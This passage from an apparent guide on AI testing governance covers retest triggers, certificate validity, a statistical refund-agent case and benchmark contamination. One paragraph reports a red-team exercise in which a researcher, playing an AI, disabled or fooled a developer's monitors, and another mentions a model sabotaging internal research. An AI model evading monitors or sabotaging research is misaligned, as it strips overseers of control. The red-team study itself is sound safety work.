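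Evaluators hold dangerous files for several developers at once, which makes them attractive targets, as the 2026 attacks on METR suggest. A developer should agree with each evaluator on a date for returning or destroying these files. The evaluator can keep the hashes and use them to check whether a transcript the developer later produces in a dispute matches the original.

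## Deciding when a change requires new tests or a new certificate

The assistant that the insurer tested in March may have gone out of use in April, when the developer updated the model. Even if the insurer keeps a perfect record of the March test for ten years, that record doesn't cover the updated assistant. To keep making its claim, the insurer has to decide which changes require a new test. It also has to check what its certificates still cover, because a certificate can still be in force after the system it was issued for has been replaced.

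Some documents link new tests to events, such as a change of model, and others link them to the calendar. Several do both.

### IMDA's triggers for applications and agents

IMDA treats testing before release as a snapshot. In the Starter Kit, it gives three occasions for testing an application again:

| Occasion | Examples | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Frequent reviews where information dates quickly, as in clinical guidance | A small, targeted part of the original tests, with more after larger changes |
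| User feedback | Users of a trial version raise topics the tests missed | The original tests, updated to cover those topics |
| Significant change | A new feature, model, system prompt or connection to another system | The same tests again |

After a significant change to the application, the company needs to test it with the same questions as before. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a different result came from the application or from the test. It needs new questions after user feedback, because the old ones missed the problems users reported.

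The table is less helpful for a hosted model that changes without notice. If the insurer reviews its assistant every three months, customers could be using an unannounced update for almost three months before anyone tests it. The insurer can shorten this delay by testing the model on its fixed reference questions every week.

IMDA groups the triggers for reviewing an agent into technical, environmental, performance and regulatory ones. The strictest response, an immediate new risk assessment, applies to changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Giving an agent more autonomy can require a full review, as can a new model.

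Environmental triggers, such as a change in the business around the agent, are easy to miss because they can occur without anyone changing the software. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. During early development, the agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents. An agent like this can become less accurate over time as its documents expire. Cyber Sierra added version and expiry information to the documents so that the agent would use only current ones.

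Giving an agent new users or new permissions can also require new tests. When GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025, it limited them to its own employees and low-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It planned to extend access in stages, and tested new safeguards before doing so. The insurer should treat its refund agent the same way. If it tested the agent on refunds of up to €50 and then raises the limit to €500, the old test doesn't cover the larger refunds, even though the model is the same.

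### What ends a legal assessment or a certificate

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts.

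Changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of an insurance-pricing system could describe the retraining it expects and the limits within which accuracy must stay. It would then need test records showing that each retrained version stayed within those limits. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system generally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. These rules do not apply before December 2027, and the refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk.

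Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice update a Model Report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. This could be further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, or a development that casts doubt on the original tests, so a report can need an update even if the model hasn't changed. When a signatory chooses to make a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

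An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a fuller audit before renewal. Between audits, the organisation has to tell its certifier about major changes to the management system. Replacing the model in one product would not usually count as a major change.

AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents, has a much shorter cycle. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical tests at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists offensive content, high-risk advice, deception and answers outside the agent's intended role among the subjects of these tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now lets companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry and cites the quarterly red teaming as independent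 validation.

Quarterly tests can still leave a new version untested for nearly three months. Repeating the whole certification after each update would be slow. Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman, says in *What is AIUC-1* that the process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. A client should ask for the date of the latest quarterly test and the version tested.

Sigman's description also suggests that AIUC may be testing its own advice, because its team helps the company fix gaps in its safeguards and then tests the agent. An independent audit follows, but the client should find out whether the auditor reruns any tests or only reads AIUC's results.

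The accreditation that AI Verify Foundation plans to give testing firms also lasts 12 months, but it doesn't cover later changes to a client's system. If the insurer's tester renews its accreditation in 2027, the renewal doesn't extend a test of the 2026 assistant to later versions.

| Scheme | Events that trigger action | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Starter Kit (voluntary) | User feedback; significant changes to the application | Depends on how quickly the subject changes |
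| IMDA's agent framework (voluntary) | Technical, environmental, performance and regulatory triggers | Audits at regular intervals; no fixed period |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Substantial modification | Notified-body certificates last at most four years for listed uses and five for products |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
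| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Major changes to the management system | Three-year certificate with yearly audits |
| AIUC-1 (voluntary) | Check the certificate's terms | 12-month certificate with tests at least every three months |
| Singapore tester accreditation (voluntary) | None for changes to a client's system | 12 months, for the testing firm |

### Testing each release or assessing the whole company

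Frontier developers also have to decide whether events or the calendar should trigger new tests. They usually arrange outside tests around a model's release, which is convenient because it has a date, it concerns an identifiable model, and the company can still call it off. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), such testing can prevent many harms, including criminals using a public model for cyberattacks, and is probably necessary.

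METR objects that some dangers arise earlier. Once a developer has trained a model, someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or the model itself can sabotage research inside the company. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* similarly proposes that developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

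Other weaknesses do not come from a new model. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model trying to evade the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. METR adds that monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so current models, whose reasoning can be monitored, would find evasion very hard. A test of one model's abilities would probably not have revealed the fault in the monitors.

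This is the best argument for periodically assessing whole companies, as the Frontier Risk Report does. METR considers this approach "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its release, though it was judging its own project.

A periodic assessment goes out of date between rounds. METR's first round covered four weeks ending on 16 March 2026, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late in the year. In the meantime, it published evaluations of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

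Developers can combine the two approaches. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and updated answers to key questions from the Frontier Risk Report. The release thus prompted OpenAI to update some of its company-wide evidence. The evaluation was more recent than the report, but METR had less control over what it could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation, while the companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report.

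It makes sense for the insurer to test the refund agent after every relevant change and review the whole refund operation once a year. The yearly review could show, for example, that staff have stopped reading the agent's alerts.

### A procedure for deciding

When something changes, the insurer can work through four steps:

1. Compare the current manifest with the one from the last test, list every difference, and classify the change by its possible effect on the claim.
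2. Choose full or partial tests, and write down the pass mark before running them.
3. Compare the results with the old record, case by case.
4. Renew, restrict or withdraw the claim, and record who decided and why.

| Kind of change | Example | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot affect the claim | A new colour for the chat window | None, but record the reason |
| It affects one well-separated part | A corrected postal address in the refund email | Cases that use this part, plus a random sample of the others |
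| It affects how the agent decides | A new model, system prompt, filter or level of autonomy | The full set |
| It widens what the agent does | A higher refund limit or a new country | The full set, plus new cases |
| Nobody knows what changed | The answers to the reference questions shift | The full set |

Errors are most likely in the second row, because a part can look separate when it isn't. If the random sample contains an unexpected failure, the insurer should run the full set.

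Where possible, the insurer should make one change at a time. If it installs a new model and a new filter on the same day and the score falls, it can't tell which caused the fall without further tests. If it must install an urgent security fix before it can run any tests, it should suspend the claim until the results are in.

The insurer can renew the claim if the new version meets the original threshold. If the evidence still supports only part of the claim, the insurer can restrict it, perhaps to an older version that it still uses or to refunds below a certain amount. It should test the restricted claim on fresh cases, because otherwise it could pick whichever part of a failed test happened to look good. If it can neither renew nor restrict the claim, it has to withdraw it.

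Retesting doesn't extend a certificate. Before a major change, the insurer should ask the certifier in writing whether the certificate will cover the new version. If it won't, the insurer should stop displaying the certificate next to that version.

### A refund agent after a model update

Suppose the insurer wants to claim that its refund agent wrongly pays in under 2% of cases. In September it tests the agent on 600 invented cases that resemble real requests, and the agent wrongly pays in 5 of them (0.83%). The one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.75%. The insurer decided beforehand to make the claim only if this bound was below 2%, so it publishes the claim.

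On 12 October the developer updates the model. The insurer runs all 600 cases again, and the agent wrongly pays in 11, or 1.83%. The upper bound is now about 3.0%. The table shows how the individual results changed:

| | Correct after the update | Wrong payment after the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 587 | 8 |
| **Wrong payment before** | 2 | 3 |

To find out whether the update made the agent worse, the insurer looks at the ten cases whose result changed. If the update had no effect, each of them was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two is

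2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

The numbers in brackets count the ways ten tosses can give zero, one or two heads, and the 2 in front allows for a split in the other direction. Ordinary variation between runs would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine (0.11). That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the test hasn't established a decline.

Even so, the evidence no longer supports the claim. With 600 cases, the upper bound stays below 2% only if the agent fails 6 or fewer. The agent failed 11, or 1.83%, and an agent with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would fail 11 or fewer about 46% of the time. The October result is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 2%.

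These conclusions are compatible because they concern different claims. Saying that the update made the agent worse requires evidence of a decline, while the insurer's claim that the agent fails in under 2% of cases requires evidence that the failure rate is that low. The October test is too weak to support either claim. If the insurer renewed its claim because it found "no significant change", it would be treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. A test with only a few cases would make this mistake easier, since it would hardly ever detect a significant change.

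A partial test could have missed the problem. A random sample of 60 of the 600 cases would have missed all eight new failures about 43% of the time.

The September result still supports the claim for the old version. If the developer still offers that version, the insurer can go back to it and limit the claim to it. Otherwise, the insurer should withdraw the claim and read the transcripts of the new failures. If six of the eight involve customers who had already received a refund for the same purchase, for example, the insurer could add an instruction to check the payment history first.

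Rerunning the same 600 cases after this repair is a useful check, but it can't re-establish the claim, because the insurer designed the repair with those cases in mind. The insurer needs new cases, preferably more than 600. With 1,500 new cases, the upper bound on the failure rate stays below 2% if the agent fails no more than 20. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this test about 92% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.83% would pass less than 10% of the time. The insurer should fix the number of cases in advance and report both the October result and the new one.

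### What an auditor would find in the file

The file for this decision would contain:

- the complete September record, including the rule that the upper bound had to be below 2%;
- the developer's notice of the update, and the insurer's note that it affected how the agent decides;
- a comparison of the two manifests, which shows that only the model version changed;
- the complete October record, with the same case numbers and scoring rules;
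- the table of changed results, both calculations, and the transcripts of all the failures;
- the decision to withdraw the claim, dated 15 October and signed by someone outside the team that built the agent;
- a list of the places where the claim appeared, such as the website and two client contracts, with the date on which the insurer corrected each one.

An auditor can recompute the figures in a few minutes and then check the scoring. The October bound would fall below 2% only if at least five of the 11 failures were scoring errors. The auditor should also read a sample of the 589 cases scored as correct, because missed failures would make the result worse.

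The auditor would also see that the updated agent served customers for up to three days while no valid test supported the public claim. The insurer could avoid this next time by testing the new version before switching to it, if the developer gives enough notice.

A dishonest file might look almost the same, except that someone had raised the limit from 2% to 3% after the October run. The timestamp on the September plan would expose this. If the insurer had a good reason to accept a higher failure rate, it could publish a new claim of "under 4%" with the reason and both dates, provided its clients knew the old claim had ended.

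### When the tests wear out

The insurer could compare September with October only because it had kept the same 600 cases. But a test can become less useful over time, because developers may train models on its questions, engineers may tune their systems to pass it, or the product may change until the cases no longer resemble real requests. The best-documented recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects.

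OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad problems from an older benchmark, and developers widely used it to report their models' progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

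OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

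That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. If a model couldn't pass any of these without inside knowledge, its score could not go much above 84%, which was close to the best score at the time.

Some models seemed to know details of the problems or solutions in advance. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. A rise in score under these conditions may come from better programming or from having seen more of the answers.

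OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Automated checks supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. Some faults made the test too easy by letting incomplete solutions pass.

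OpenAI competes with other developers on these benchmarks, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the audits. But its evidence includes leaks in its own model and a mistake in its own advice, which makes the findings harder to dismiss as self-serving. Anyone replacing a worn-out test would do well to audit the replacement before relying on it.

A comparison can be unfair even when the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls the benchmark flawed and notes that Epoch uses only 484 of the 500 problems. Epoch also made a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026. If one model was tested before the upgrade and another after it, their scores may differ because of the scaffold.

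The insurer can keep two sets of test cases. It reuses a fixed set to detect changes between versions, and bases its public claims on fresh cases that its engineers haven't seen. If it finds a wrong answer key for an old case, it should correct the key, give the set a new version number and rescore the saved transcripts from every run it wants to compare.

When the fixed set needs replacing, the insurer should run the old and new sets on the same version of the agent, so that later readers don't mistake a difference between the sets for a decline in the agent. If the agent fails 1% of the old cases and 3% of the new ones, with enough cases to rule out chance, and the new cases resemble current refund requests more closely, the insurer should withdraw the claim of "under 2%" even though the agent hasn't changed.
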